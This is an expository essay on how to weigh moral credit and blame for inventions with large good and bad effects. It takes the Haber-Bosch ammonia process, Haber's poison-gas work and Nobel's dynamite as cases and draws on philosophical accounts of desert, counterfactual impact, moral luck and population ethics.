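# Moral Credit and Blame for Inventions with Enormous Good and Bad Effects

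## What does it mean to give an inventor net moral credit?

Net moral credit is an overall judgement of a person or organisation that weighs the good they get credit for against the harm they are blamed for. People are most tempted to make such a judgement when an invention has done both great good and great harm. Synthetic ammonia is the usual example. In the early twentieth century, the German chemist Fritz Haber worked out how to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF scaled the reaction up to factory size. The Adam Smith Institute's *Fritz Haber fixed nitrogen* recounts that the Haber-Bosch process could produce huge quantities of ammonia for both fertilizers and explosives.

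Knowledge or products that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual-use. Alfred Nobel's dynamite was dual-use because people used it both to cut tunnels and to kill. The products of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are also dual-use, because a model that can find a weakness in software can help someone repair it or break in.

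The question is whether the world owes the inventor of such a process thanks for the food, blame for the shells, or the difference between the two. Haber's case also includes his initiative in bringing chemical weapons to the First World War, which was a separate act from making ammonia. *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty* (Friedrich, 2019) ranks him among the few scientists who have done most for humankind, and traces the controversy over him mostly to that initiative.

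### Four questions in one

The question "how much credit does the inventor deserve?" is difficult partly because it can mean at least four things. The first is how good the invention was for the world, counting everyone it helped or hurt. The second is how much of that effect is due to the inventor, when other people worked on the same problem and might have solved it anyway. The third is whether the inventor acted rightly in developing the invention, publishing it, or selling it to a given buyer. The fourth is whether the inventor deserves praise or blame, which depends on knowledge, motive and choice as well as on results.

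A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. Ruth, a chemist at a small firm, finds a cheap way to make a powder that disinfects drinking water but is poisonous when concentrated. Over twenty years, it prevents 100,000 deaths from waterborne disease, and poisoners use it to kill 1,000 people. A rival laboratory was six months behind Ruth with the same method. She wanted the bonus and gave no thought to making water safer. In the first year, she also sold a drum of the concentrate to a man who paid cash, would not give his name and asked whether people could taste it. He later poisoned twelve people with it.

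Anyone who wants to give Ruth a single score has to decide whether it measures the invention's effects, her own contribution, the rightness of her acts, or what she deserves. The invention was good for the world, saving 99,000 more lives than it took. Ruth's own contribution is much smaller. If the rival would have sold the same powder to the same customers, she only made it available six months earlier. At a steady 5,000 deaths prevented and 50 caused each year, that comes to 2,500 lives saved and 25 lost. Inventing the powder was right by almost any standard, and selling that drum was wrong. She seems to deserve little praise for the invention, since she would have been just as happy to invent a hair dye for the same bonus, but she does seem to deserve blame for selling the drum.

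People most often miss the distinction between acting wrongly and deserving blame. Suppose the man with the cash had instead carried perfect forged papers from a hospital. The sale would still have led to twelve deaths, but few would blame Ruth for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their effects, has a similar case. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the runaway dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Some utilitarians, who count effects in terms of well-being, accept that buying the ticket was wrong because of how it turned out. They call it "blameless wrongdoing" because Alice meant well and could not have foreseen the crash. Others find that absurd and judge the act by the consequences she could have expected, but neither group blames her.

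An act can likewise have good results without earning the agent praise. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, separates an act's moral desirability (whether it is right, and how good or grave it is) from its moral worth, the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. Two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on an accountant's advice. The gifts are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve equal praise. On Arpaly's account, a person earns praise for doing the right thing only by doing it for the reasons that make it right. The person does not have to be thinking about duty. Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. He is still praiseworthy if he helps because he has come to see Jim as a person. An engineer who works late because people are hungry also passes this test,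 even without ever thinking of the work as moral, but Ruth does not.

Utilitarians can agree. Arpaly points out that John Stuart Mill thought motive has nothing to do with whether an act is right, but a great deal to do with how we should judge the agent. So a person can judge whether an invention was good strictly by its consequences, without treating their total as a measure of the inventor's personal merit.

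In everyday judgement, people tend to merge these questions, letting how much difference someone made affect their verdict on the person. Wu and Gerstenberg found in *If not me, then who?* that how easily a person could be replaced affects how responsible others hold that person for an outcome.

### Causing an outcome and answering for it

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about an outcome, whether or not anyone deserves praise or blame for it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car breaking down. When people hold a captain responsible for a shipwreck, they also mean that the captain is the one who ought to answer for it, though they know that the weather and the rocks helped cause it too.

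Moral responsibility requires more than causation, and one of the other requirements is knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it. Haber and Bosch helped cause both the harvests and the shells, but that alone does not settle what they deserve for either.

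The other condition in nearly every theory is control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, start from the premise that people are blameworthy only for things within their control, and ask what kind of control this requires. They follow the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that an agent has enough control if the act came from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons and the outcome depended in the right way on the act. The agent need not have been able to do otherwise.

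The requirement that an outcome depend on a person's act is hard to apply to inventions. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it. The lake would have been poisoned without any one of them, so on a strict reading of Fischer and Ravizza's test, the outcome did not depend on any of them and none is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think this must be wrong. They suggest a looser test, which requires only that the person's act make the difference in at least one possible scenario. All three people meet it, because each portion would have been decisive if exactly one of the others had poured. They concede that the looser test may be too weak and that the correct one probably lies somewhere between the two. When several laboratories are close to the same discovery, removing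 any one of them may change very little, but the lake case shows that it does not follow that nobody is responsible for the result.

Knowledge and control would also determine what goes into an inventor's moral account, if such an account existed. The philosopher Joel Feinberg spoke, with some irony, of a "moral bank account" that sums a life's credits and debits (*Praise and Blame*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Michael Zimmerman's "ledger of life" is a more careful version. *The Strawsonian and Ledger Conception of Moral Responsibility* (Cuypers 2019) illustrates it with marks from minus ten to plus ten, such as minus ten for a murder, plus nine for saving a life and plus one for a donation. An entry is correct only if the person knew that the act was right or wrong and had control over it. The ledger records acts and leaves out their later consequences, so Ruth's would have an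 entry for selling the drum but none for the 100,000 lives. Net moral credit in this sense is very different from an invention's net effect, even if the entries can be added up.

### Looking back and looking forward

The questions so far have been about what an inventor deserves for something that has already happened. An older rival view justifies praise and blame by the good they do in future. The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a reward or punishment should be applied to be effective. J. J. C. Smart held a similar view in 1961. He thought that blaming people means judging their behaviour to be bad and taking them to be the sort of people who would have refrained if given a motive.

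This view has an odd consequence for famous inventors, most of whom are dead. Nothing anyone says now can change Haber's conduct, so the only forward-looking reason to praise or blame him is the effect on living chemists. That may be a good reason to put up a statue or take one down, but it does not seem to be what people disagree about when they argue over whether he deserves one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace makes much the same objection to Smart. He argues that blame is an attitude directed at the person who did wrong, whereas an approach based on good outcomes extends to anyone our response might influence. In exceptional cases, such an approach could even recommend treating a person known to be innocent as blameworthy.

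Desert and usefulness are both legitimate questions, but answering one does not answer the other. A government deciding whether to fund Ruth's next project should care a lot about her sales habits and fairly little about whether her old bonus was a shabby motive.

"Forward-looking" has a second meaning, which matters more for inventors who are still at work. Van de Poel and Sand define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Drawing on the political theorist Robert Goodin, they say this involves satisfying yourself that a process is in place to bring the result about, checking from time to time that it still works, and changing it when it no longer seems likely to work. Ruth would have to know where her concentrate goes, and tighten the sales procedure when drums go missing. Someone who does all this properly has met the obligation,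 even if things still go wrong.

They also divide backward-looking responsibility into three kinds. Blameworthiness means that blame would be appropriate. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's part in what happened, and a reasonable suspicion that the person had control is enough to create it. If you suddenly slap someone during a conversation, they may fairly demand to know why, even if it turns out that you had a seizure and are not to blame. Liability is an obligation to put things right, and on some views causing the harm is enough to create it. In the earlier case of the forged hospital papers, Ruth is not to blame for the twelve deaths, but she owes the families an account of how the sale came about and may well owe them help.

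There is disagreement about how much of this should fall on innovators. Van de Poel and Sand (2018), in *Varieties of responsibility*, start from "responsible innovation", the idea of which suggests that innovators have duties to society and to users beyond those people commonly assign them. These duties are hard to allocate because innovation involves many agents and its effects are difficult to predict. The 2023 paper adds that the risks of new technologies, including artificial intelligence, may be impossible to know before they materialise. A strict control principle would then seem to excuse the innovator. Van de Poel and Sand argue instead that a person can reasonably take on responsibility for something they do not yet control and then work to gain control of it. Doing so is usually admirable but not strictly required. Still, any judgement of an inventor should consider whether they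 watched for harm after the invention and tried to limit it.

### Three methods

There are three main ways to assign credit and blame for an invention. Consequentialist accounting judges a contribution by the sum of its good and bad effects, either the actual effects or those that could have been expected at the time. Ruth's 99,000 is a sum of actual effects. The second method measures counterfactual impact, the value of the world with the contribution minus its value without it. This depends on replaceability (how likely someone else was to make the same contribution, and how soon) and lead time (how much earlier the invention arrived because of this contributor). The third method holds contributors responsible for foreseeable misuse, meaning harmful use by others that a reasonable person in their position would have seen as a real possibility. It applies even though the damage was done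 by an intervening agent, a person whose free choice comes between the contributor's act and the harm.

Consequentialist accounting is the obvious way to judge how good an invention was for the world. Consequentialists can also apply it to the invention's expected effects to judge whether the inventor acted rightly. Counterfactual impact is better suited to isolating one person's part in a joint result, which consequentialist accounting cannot do. In an example from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quoted on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a true impact of less than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job. 80,000 Hours later cautioned, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, that it is very hard to know what would have happened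 otherwise, and that halving a large harm still leaves a large harm.

Whether an inventor acted rightly and whether they deserve blame both depend partly on the misuse they could have foreseen by paying attention, even if they did not foresee it. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism, Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten. He could easily have foreseen that they would fall ill, but his young son Don could not, because Don does not know that rotten meat makes people sick. Much of the argument over inventors is about whether they, like Bob, could have foreseen the harm.

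None of the three methods accounts for motive. That may not matter much for blame, since carelessness is enough to earn it. Praise is harder to earn, and deciding whether an inventor deserves it also requires something like Arpaly's test and some evidence of why the inventor did the work.

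## What did synthetic ammonia and dynamite do, and how are the totals counted?

People usually quote two figures for synthetic ammonia: about half of the world's population depends on it for food, and explosives made from it contributed to 100 to 150 million deaths in war. Anyone can check the calculation behind the food figure, but there is almost no calculation behind the death toll.

### From the laboratory to the first plant

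Plants need nitrogen, but they cannot use the nitrogen that makes up 78 per cent of air because its atoms are bound tightly in pairs. Farmers used to rely on manure, legumes and limited natural stocks such as Peruvian guano and Chilean saltpetre (sodium nitrate). In 1898, the British chemist William Crookes publicly urged chemists to find a way to fix nitrogen from the air. Several of the best, including Wilhelm Ostwald and Walther Nernst, tried to combine nitrogen directly with hydrogen and failed.

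The reaction, N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃, runs in both directions. Heat speeds it up but also breaks the ammonia up again. High pressure favours ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two. According to Friedrich, Haber and his young collaborator from England, Robert Le Rossignol, kept the temperature as low and the pressure as high as they could, and used the metal osmium as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. They then drew off the ammonia and sent the unused gases through again. At 550 degrees Celsius and 175 atmospheres, a single pass yielded 8 per cent ammonia, and repeated passes brought the yield to over 90 per cent. They demonstrated the apparatus to BASF on 2 July 1909.

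Le Rossignol developed much of the equipment that withstood the pressure, including a new kind of valve. Haber gave him 40 per cent of the royalties, which is one numerical measure of his share of the credit.

Osmium was too expensive for a factory, so Carl Bosch's team at BASF ran tens of thousands of experiments to find a replacement, according to *Bread and Bombs from Air*, an account by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Haber had done the work. Bosch and his co-worker Alwin Mittasch found one in Swedish iron ore, which contains traces of aluminium and potassium. Haber had tested pure iron a hundred times, and remarked in 1910 how odd it was that impure iron worked. Chemists did not fully understand why until the 1980s. BASF's first plant, at Oppau, fixed about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in 1913, its first year. A century later, the world was producing more than 120 million tons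 a year, according to Slate (2013).

### How to count the people fed

Vaclav Smil estimated in 2002 that about 40 per cent of humanity around 2000 owed its survival to the Haber-Bosch process. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) put the share at 44 per cent for 2000 and 48 per cent for 2008.

The method is to estimate how many people farming could have supported without synthetic nitrogen and subtract that from the actual population. Erisman reports that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Better seeds, machines and irrigation caused some of that rise. Erisman assumes that without additional nitrogen, these improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. The article does not show the rest of the calculation, but these numbers nearly reproduce its result. Raising 1.9 by 20 per cent gives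 about 2.3 people per hectare, which is 53 per cent of 4.3. The remaining 47 per cent depend on synthetic nitrogen.

The result is quite sensitive to the assumed 20 per cent. If the other improvements would have raised productivity by 50 per cent on their own, the same calculation gives 34 per cent of people dependent. If they would have achieved nothing, it gives 56 per cent. It is hard to say which figure is closest to the truth, because plant breeders developed many modern varieties to respond to heavy fertilizing, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Erisman also cites an independent analysis of long-term experiments and national statistics, which attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the increase in crop yields to nitrogen fertilizer. That is consistent with the estimate, although it measures yields rather than the number of people who depend on the fertilizer.

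The calculation also assumes a fixed area of farmland. Without fertilizer, farmers would probably have ploughed up more forest and grassland, which would have replaced some of the missing food.

Diet makes a larger difference. Animals turn nitrogen into food much less efficiently than crops do, so a population that eats a lot of meat needs far more fertilizer. Friedrich, citing later work by Erisman, notes that about 40 per cent of food goes to waste. He writes that without waste and overeating, the biosphere could feed 6 billion people. Only 1.6 billion of the 7.6 billion then alive, or about a fifth, would then have needed synthetic nitrogen. The "half of humanity" figure therefore depends on current diets and levels of waste.

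Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) explains why farmers could not have replaced much synthetic fertilizer by using more manure or growing more beans, which fix their own nitrogen. In Western Europe in the late nineteenth century, legumes typically yielded less than half as much as staple cereals. Manure only returns nitrogen already on the farm. Today's herds produce a lot of it, but they eat feed grown with synthetic fertilizer, so part of the nitrogen in their manure came from a Haber-Bosch plant. Counting all of that manure as an alternative source would therefore count some nitrogen twice.

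The most recent series adds little new evidence. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) takes the shares from Erisman's chart, holds them at 48 per cent for every year after 2008, and multiplies by world population. Its total has therefore grown since 2008 only because the population has. For 2023, with about 8.1 billion people, the total is 3.9 billion. A 2023 paper by Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli gives about 3.8 billion for 2019, which is consistent with the series.

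Erisman's best-known figure, 4 billion, counts people born since 1908, about 42 per cent of all births, whereas the "around 4 billion" in the 2017 article counts people alive now. Many of these people would otherwise never have been born, so neither figure is a number of lives saved in the ordinary sense. Whether an added life is a benefit is a separate question.

### Explosives and the war deaths

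Factories make explosives from ammonia by oxidising it to nitric acid, which they can use to make ammonium nitrate, nitroglycerine and TNT. Germany was the world's largest importer of Chilean saltpetre in 1914 and used it for both fertilizer and explosives, so this process mattered enormously once the British naval blockade cut off the supply. Friedrich concludes that the chemical industry's output of nitrates and nitro compounds enabled Germany to keep fighting. Erisman writes that synthetic ammonia may have prevented a swift Allied victory.

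Besides inventing the process, Haber worked his way into the circle of German decision-makers. He was behind what historians call the "Saltpetre Coup", in which BASF took control of much of the country's production of the main explosive ingredients around 1916 and 1917. State loans paid for a large part of the build-up, and hyperinflation later wiped out the debts. Friedrich thinks such an expansion could never have happened in peacetime. If so, war spending also paid for some of the capacity that later made fertilizer.

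Using ammonia to make shells left less of it for fertilizer. KIT blames the resulting shortage for the deaths of roughly 800,000 Germans from malnutrition. It seems wrong to attribute all of these deaths to the diversion of ammonia, because the blockade also kept out food, and without the Haber-Bosch process Germany would have had even less nitrogen for fertilizer and explosives.

The figure of 100 to 150 million comes from Erisman, who writes that the use of this nitrogen in ammunition "can be directly linked" to that many deaths in armed conflicts throughout the twentieth century. The source is an online historical atlas by Matthew White, and Erisman gives no derivation. A proper one would take several steps. It would:

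- count only war deaths after 1913, when the first plant opened;
- remove people who died of hunger or disease, or by weapons that owed nothing to nitrogen explosives;
- estimate how much of the remaining ammunition contained synthetic nitrogen;
- subtract the people whom armies would have killed anyway, with explosives made from saltpetre.

Erisman does none of this. The figure looks like an estimate of all deaths in armed conflict, so it is best treated as a rough upper limit.

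Simply subtracting the deaths from the number of people fed is therefore a mistake, because the two are counted differently. The number fed is the difference between the actual world and an imagined one without synthetic nitrogen, whereas the number of deaths is a gross count, with no such comparison. Counting the deaths the same way would lower their total, perhaps by a lot.

### Nitrogen pollution

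According to Erisman, farming used about 100 million tons of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but people consumed only 17 million tons in crops, dairy and meat. Some of the rest returns to the air as harmless nitrogen gas, which wastes the energy used to fix it, about 1 per cent of the world's primary energy supply. The remainder moves through air, soil and water, where a single molecule can do several kinds of damage.

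Emissions of ammonia and nitric oxide have risen about fivefold since pre-industrial times, and the flow of reactive nitrogen from land to coastal waters has doubled. In large regions, more than 10 kilograms of nitrogen settle on each hectare every year, compared with a natural level of half a kilogram or less. The results include algal blooms, acid soils, fine particles in the air and the loss of plants that thrive on poor soil. One possible benefit is that nitrogen falling on forests can help them store carbon, but estimates of how much vary tenfold.

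Erisman doesn't estimate the monetary cost or death toll of this pollution, so people tend to leave it out when they compare the billions fed with the millions killed. Our World in Data argues that farmers in many countries could use less fertilizer without producing less, which means that some of the pollution didn't help produce more food. A fair account would blame that part on how people used the invention.

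### Haber's gas programme

Haber's work on poison gas was a separate act. On 22 April 1915, German troops released a cloud of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, in an attack that Haber organised and personally oversaw. He turned his institute in Berlin into a centre for developing chemical weapons and protection against them. Mustard gas, which Germany first used in July 1917, was also his idea. He urged the high command to use it only if Germany could win before the Allies had their own. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 to 92,000 soldiers on all sides and injured another 1.3 million. Those totals include the victims of Allied gas attacks, which began within months of Ypres.

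Chemical weapons do not belong in the account of ammonia. Sachs (2024), in *Between Research and Responsibility*, mistakenly writes that ammonia production led directly to them. Manufacturers make chlorine from salt, and neither chlorine nor mustard gas contains nitrogen. Ammonia contributed only indirectly, because explosives made from synthetic ammonia helped Germany stay in the war, which left more time for gas to be used.

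People also connect Haber with Zyklon B, the cyanide product that the SS used to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. After the First World War, scientists at Haber's institute worked on an earlier cyanide fumigant, Zyklon A, for killing insects. Degesch, a pest-control company that Haber had helped to set up, later developed Zyklon B, also as a pesticide. Haber died in 1934, years before the SS used it to kill people.

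The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also separated Haber's work on ammonia from his work on gas, in a way that flattered him. It awarded him the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the synthesis of ammonia, and he received it at a ceremony in June 1920. According to Friedrich, nobody there mentioned explosives or gas. The Allies had earlier put Haber on a list of 895 alleged war criminals, though they later dropped his name, and at the time of the ceremony he was guiding a secret German programme to continue work on chemical weapons. A judgment of Haber should take gas into account, even though a judgment of the ammonia process can reasonably leave it out.

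### Dynamite at work and at war

Dynamite began with nitroglycerine, which the Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero discovered in the 1840s. A drop exploded in a test tube and scarred his face for life. He kept the discovery quiet for over a year, and later said the thought of its victims made him almost ashamed to admit it. Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safe enough to use. An explosion at his factory killed his brother Emil in 1864. Nobel then found that kieselguhr, a soft, absorbent earth, could soak up the liquid and stabilise it, and he patented the mixture as dynamite in 1867. Sachs gives Nobel's output as 11 tons that year and 3,120 tons in 1874.

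Most of dynamite's benefit was in construction and mining. The University of Bristol's *Alfred Nobel* credits it with drastically cutting the cost of blasting rock, drilling tunnels and building roads and canals. Peter Nobel's *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001) lists the Gotthard railway tunnel through the Alps, the Panama Canal and the Suez Canal among the projects it made possible. Suez can hardly be right, because digging there began in 1859 and the canal opened in 1869, only two years after the patent. Dynamite must also have saved some lives directly, because it replaced liquid nitroglycerin, which had exploded by accident in New York, San Francisco, Panama and elsewhere. None of these accounts estimates how many.

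The evidence that dynamite was used as a weapon of war is weaker than its reputation suggests. Peter Nobel reports only hearsay that the Germans used it against France in 1870. Wulff compared Alfred Nobel's explosives with the development of Swedish sea mines and found that the explosives never entered the Swedish navy's arsenals. Alfred Nobel's main military product was ballistite, a nearly smokeless propellant for guns that he set out to patent in 1887. He bought the Bofors gun factory in 1894. Developing ballistite and buying Bofors were also separate acts from inventing dynamite, and someone who blames him for artillery should blame him for those two acts.

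Terrorists used dynamite, which was cheap, portable and powerful. Irish republicans bombed London with it in the 1880s. Sachs mentions terrorism only in passing and gives no death toll for it. He cites 6 to 7.5 million deaths in the First World War but concedes that they cannot be blamed on Nobel. Dynamite therefore has no counterpart to ammonia's two big numbers, and any figure for its net effect in lives would be a guess.

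### What Nobel thought, and the obituary

Nobel believed that terrible weapons would prevent war. He is supposed to have told the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." Peter Nobel dates the remark to 1892 and the University of Bristol to 1891. Nobel reasoned that civilised nations would disband their troops once two armies could annihilate each other in a second. The First World War, which began eighteen years after his death, is evidence against his belief, though the armies of 1914 were nowhere near able to destroy each other that quickly.

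Alfred Nobel was also impatient with the peace movement. He told von Suttner that calls for disarmament were close to ridiculous, and preferred compulsory armistices and, later, joint military action against any state that broke the peace. He defended Bofors by arguing that national defence needs a national arms industry, but he wished a devil would come and enrich hell with other arms makers. Peter Nobel thinks Alfred saw his own motives as those of an inventor, and so as different from theirs.

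Alfred Nobel's brother Ludvig died in Cannes in April 1888, as Åsbrink (2011) recounts from the family's letters. Sachs quotes a notice in *Le Figaro* that mistakenly announced the death there of the inventor of dynamite, describing him as a man who could not easily pass for a benefactor of humanity. This much supports the popular story, in which Alfred founded his prizes out of guilt after reading in a French newspaper that "the merchant of death is dead". But the notice does not contain that phrase.

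Sachs traces the fuller story to biographies published in 1959 and 1991. Andrews, writing for the History channel's website, reports that historians have never found an original copy of the "merchant of death" obituary. Sachs's source for the *Figaro* wording is a thread on a question-and-answer website, so even the better-attested notice could use stronger evidence.

The evidence that an obituary changed Alfred Nobel's will is weaker still. Peter Nobel finds nothing to suggest that Alfred had a bad conscience, and the Nobel Peace Center's *Alfred Nobel* credits von Suttner's influence instead. Both may prefer the kinder version, since Peter Nobel is a descendant of Ludvig and the Center is devoted to the prize, but the dates support their account. Alfred wrote to von Suttner about plans for a peace prize in January 1893, nearly five years after Ludvig's death and after a long correspondence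 with her about how to prevent war. A newspaper probably did report Alfred's death by mistake, but there is no good evidence that it called him a merchant of death or that the prizes were an admission of guilt.

### What the totals leave open

The totals for ammonia and dynamite overlap. Once factories were making nitroglycerine from synthetic ammonia, a single stick of dynamite could depend on the work of Haber, Bosch, Nobel and Sobrero, and anyone it killed could be counted in the totals for both inventions. Double counting also occurs within each invention. If Haber, Le Rossignol, Bosch and Mittasch each get credit for feeding 4 billion people, the credit adds up to 16 billion people, about twice as many as are alive. A gross total counts what happened through an invention, and has to be divided in some way before it measures what any one person did. It also counts deaths from a shell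 and people fed by bread as equally the chemist's work, although a gunner chose to fire the shell.

The totals also don't show what would have happened without a particular inventor. Erisman's calculation compares the actual world with one that has no synthetic nitrogen, not one that lacks only Haber. Other chemists wanted the same reaction, and costlier ways of fixing nitrogen already existed. If a rival had got the process running by 1920 instead, nearly all of the 3.9 billion people in the 2023 estimate would still be eating food grown with synthetic nitrogen, but Germany would have had to fight the First World War without Haber's ammonia.

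## Can the good and the harm be added into one sum?

To add harvests and shells together, a consequentialist has to give every effect of an invention a value, positive for the good effects and negative for the bad ones. If an act has n effects with values v₁ to vₙ, its actual value is

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the traditional view counts as an effect everything that would not have happened without the act, including deaths from shells that other people fired.

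An act with a positive total can still be wrong. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) sets out the standard statement of objective consequentialism, on which a right action is one that has the best consequences. Suppose Ruth, whose disinfectant saved 99,000 more lives than it took, could instead have sold only a dilute form that cleaned water just as well but was useless to poisoners. Selling the concentrate would then have been wrong, despite its total of plus 99,000, because the dilute form would have been better by 1,000 lives.

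Nobody knows the actual value of an act when they choose it. Expected value uses what they can know. List the ways things could turn out, work out the total value of each (V₁, V₂ and so on), multiply each total by its probability at the time of the choice, and add the results:

EV = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₘVₘ

In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) recommends a crude calculation of this sort to scientists whose work could end in catastrophe. One case is a group of Australian researchers who put a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and found that the new virus defeated vaccination. Someone might try the same with smallpox. If the chance that this happens and kills 100 million people is one in a million, the expected harm is 100 deaths. A tally of the experiment's expected effects should include those deaths even if nobody ever makes the weapon.

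### Good decisions and good luck

Ranking inventors by actual value can give a different order from ranking them by expected value. Anna and Ben each develop a water treatment that has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people and a 10 per cent chance of turning toxic and killing 5,000. The expected value of each is 900 minus 500, or 400 lives saved. Anna's treatment works, but Ben's turns toxic. Joe releases a treatment with a 10 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 90 per cent chance of killing 2,000, which gives an expected value of minus 800. By luck, it saves the 10,000. By actual value, Joe did best and Ben did worst. By expected value, Anna and Ben chose equally well, and Joe should not have released his treatment.

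The sum depends heavily on which probabilities are used. If they are the inventor's own, wishful thinking raises the total. Alfred Nobel believed that terrible weapons would prevent war, so by his own probabilities his gun propellant had a very high expected value. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, mentions the alternative of using the probabilities that the person's evidence supported at the time. Nobel's belief would then add little to the sum, because he had little evidence for it.

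Judging people by results also runs into the problem of moral luck, which the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised in the 1970s. Most people accept that blame requires control but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) points out, they also seem to break this principle. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver hits a child, people tend to blame that driver more, although the child was there by pure chance.

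Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine, was lucky. Koepsell points out that he tested it by deliberately trying to infect a child, without consent, animal studies or adequate controls. The vaccine protected the boy, and Jenner's work went on to save many millions of lives. If the boy had died, Jenner would have a different reputation for the same decision.

Michael Zimmerman, whose "ledger of life" leaves out consequences, keeps the principle of control by separating what a person is responsible for from how responsible they are. Ben is responsible for 5,000 deaths and Anna for 1,000 rescues, but on this view neither is more blameworthy than the other. David Enoch supports the same conclusion by comparing moral judgement with judgements of rationality. When a basketball coach picks a player to take the last shot of a tied game, we can judge the choice by the odds, whether or not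 the ball goes in. Enoch adds that the quality of a choice predicts future behaviour better than one result does, so a funder choosing between Ben and Joe should back Ben.

People may judge by results partly because they mistakenly infer carelessness from harm. When Kneer and Machery gave participants pairs of stories that differed only in how things turned out, the participants tended to blame both agents equally. People who read only one story blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, but nearly all of the difference arose because they thought the agent had been more negligent. Anyone who judges Haber's laboratory work in 1909 in light of the war that followed risks making the same mistake.

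Luck in a person's circumstances is harder to remove from moral judgments. Haber ran a gas programme partly because he was a gifted chemist in Germany in 1915. Zimmerman holds that someone who would freely have done the same in Haber's place is just as blameworthy, even if they spent the war making soap in Argentina. This is hard to accept. The critic Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist a tyrant. She would collaborate if she lived under one, but she hardly seems as blameworthy as a real collaborator.

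### Praise has effects of its own

Even if an invention does far more good than harm, a consequentialist must still ask whether praising the inventor would do good, because praise has effects of its own. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) wrote that in distributing praise a utilitarian should mainly consider "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise". Self-love may be necessary to society, but people will always have enough of it, so there is little point in praising it. The same is true of an inventor's desire for patents and fame. Checking who is buying the concentrate is much rarer, and praise might make it more common. Sidgwick also suggests praising people when their conduct tends to produce more happiness than an average person's would in the same circumstances.

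Smart (1956) gives a starker example in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. Near Berchtesgaden in 1938, a man dives in to save a drowning person, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart thinks that the rescue was wrong because of its consequences, but that a utilitarian should still praise the rescuer, since praise strengthens courage and benevolence, and the next person saved may be Churchill.

It can also be useful to condemn an act that was right. Smart imagines someone who promises a dying friend to give the friend's money to a jockey club, but secretly gives it to a hospital instead. That may be the best thing to do, and other people may still be right to condemn it if they find out. Similarly, a scientist who breaks a safety rule and happens to do a lot of good might deserve a reprimand on purely utilitarian grounds.

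In *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, Mason (2015) objects, much as Wallace does, that praise and blame in the more important sense are attitudes, and compares them with beliefs. The reason to believe there is a tree outside the window is that there is one, and the benefits of believing it are irrelevant. Mason seems right. Smart's argument explains when people should express praise, but not whether the person praised deserves it. Mason also mentions Manuel Vargas's more moderate view that good consequences justify the whole practice of holding people responsible but do not decide each case.

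### People who would not otherwise have existed

Many of the people whom synthetic ammonia feeds would never have existed without it. Whether their lives count as a benefit depends on how one values populations of different sizes.

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so every additional life worth living makes the world better unless it reduces other people's well-being by at least as much as it adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a government deciding whether to provide free contraceptives. Without them, overcrowding will make everyone worse off, but the extra people's lives will still be good enough to raise the total. The total view seems to imply that the government should not provide them, which many utilitarians find implausible. Some of them judge outcomes by average well-being instead, which favours providing the contraceptives. On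 the average view, ammonia gets credit only for raising average well-being, not for adding people.

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and people who never exist do not miss anything. Jan Narveson's version is that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this approach, ammonia gets credit for feeding people who would otherwise have gone hungry, but not for the existence of people who would otherwise never have been born.

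Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows that it is hard to say who would have existed anyway. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm. As Greaves explains, delaying conception by even a few seconds would almost certainly produce a different child, and small changes to one person's day delay many other people. Synthetic ammonia altered diets, jobs and at least one world war, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive was probably someone who would not have existed without it.

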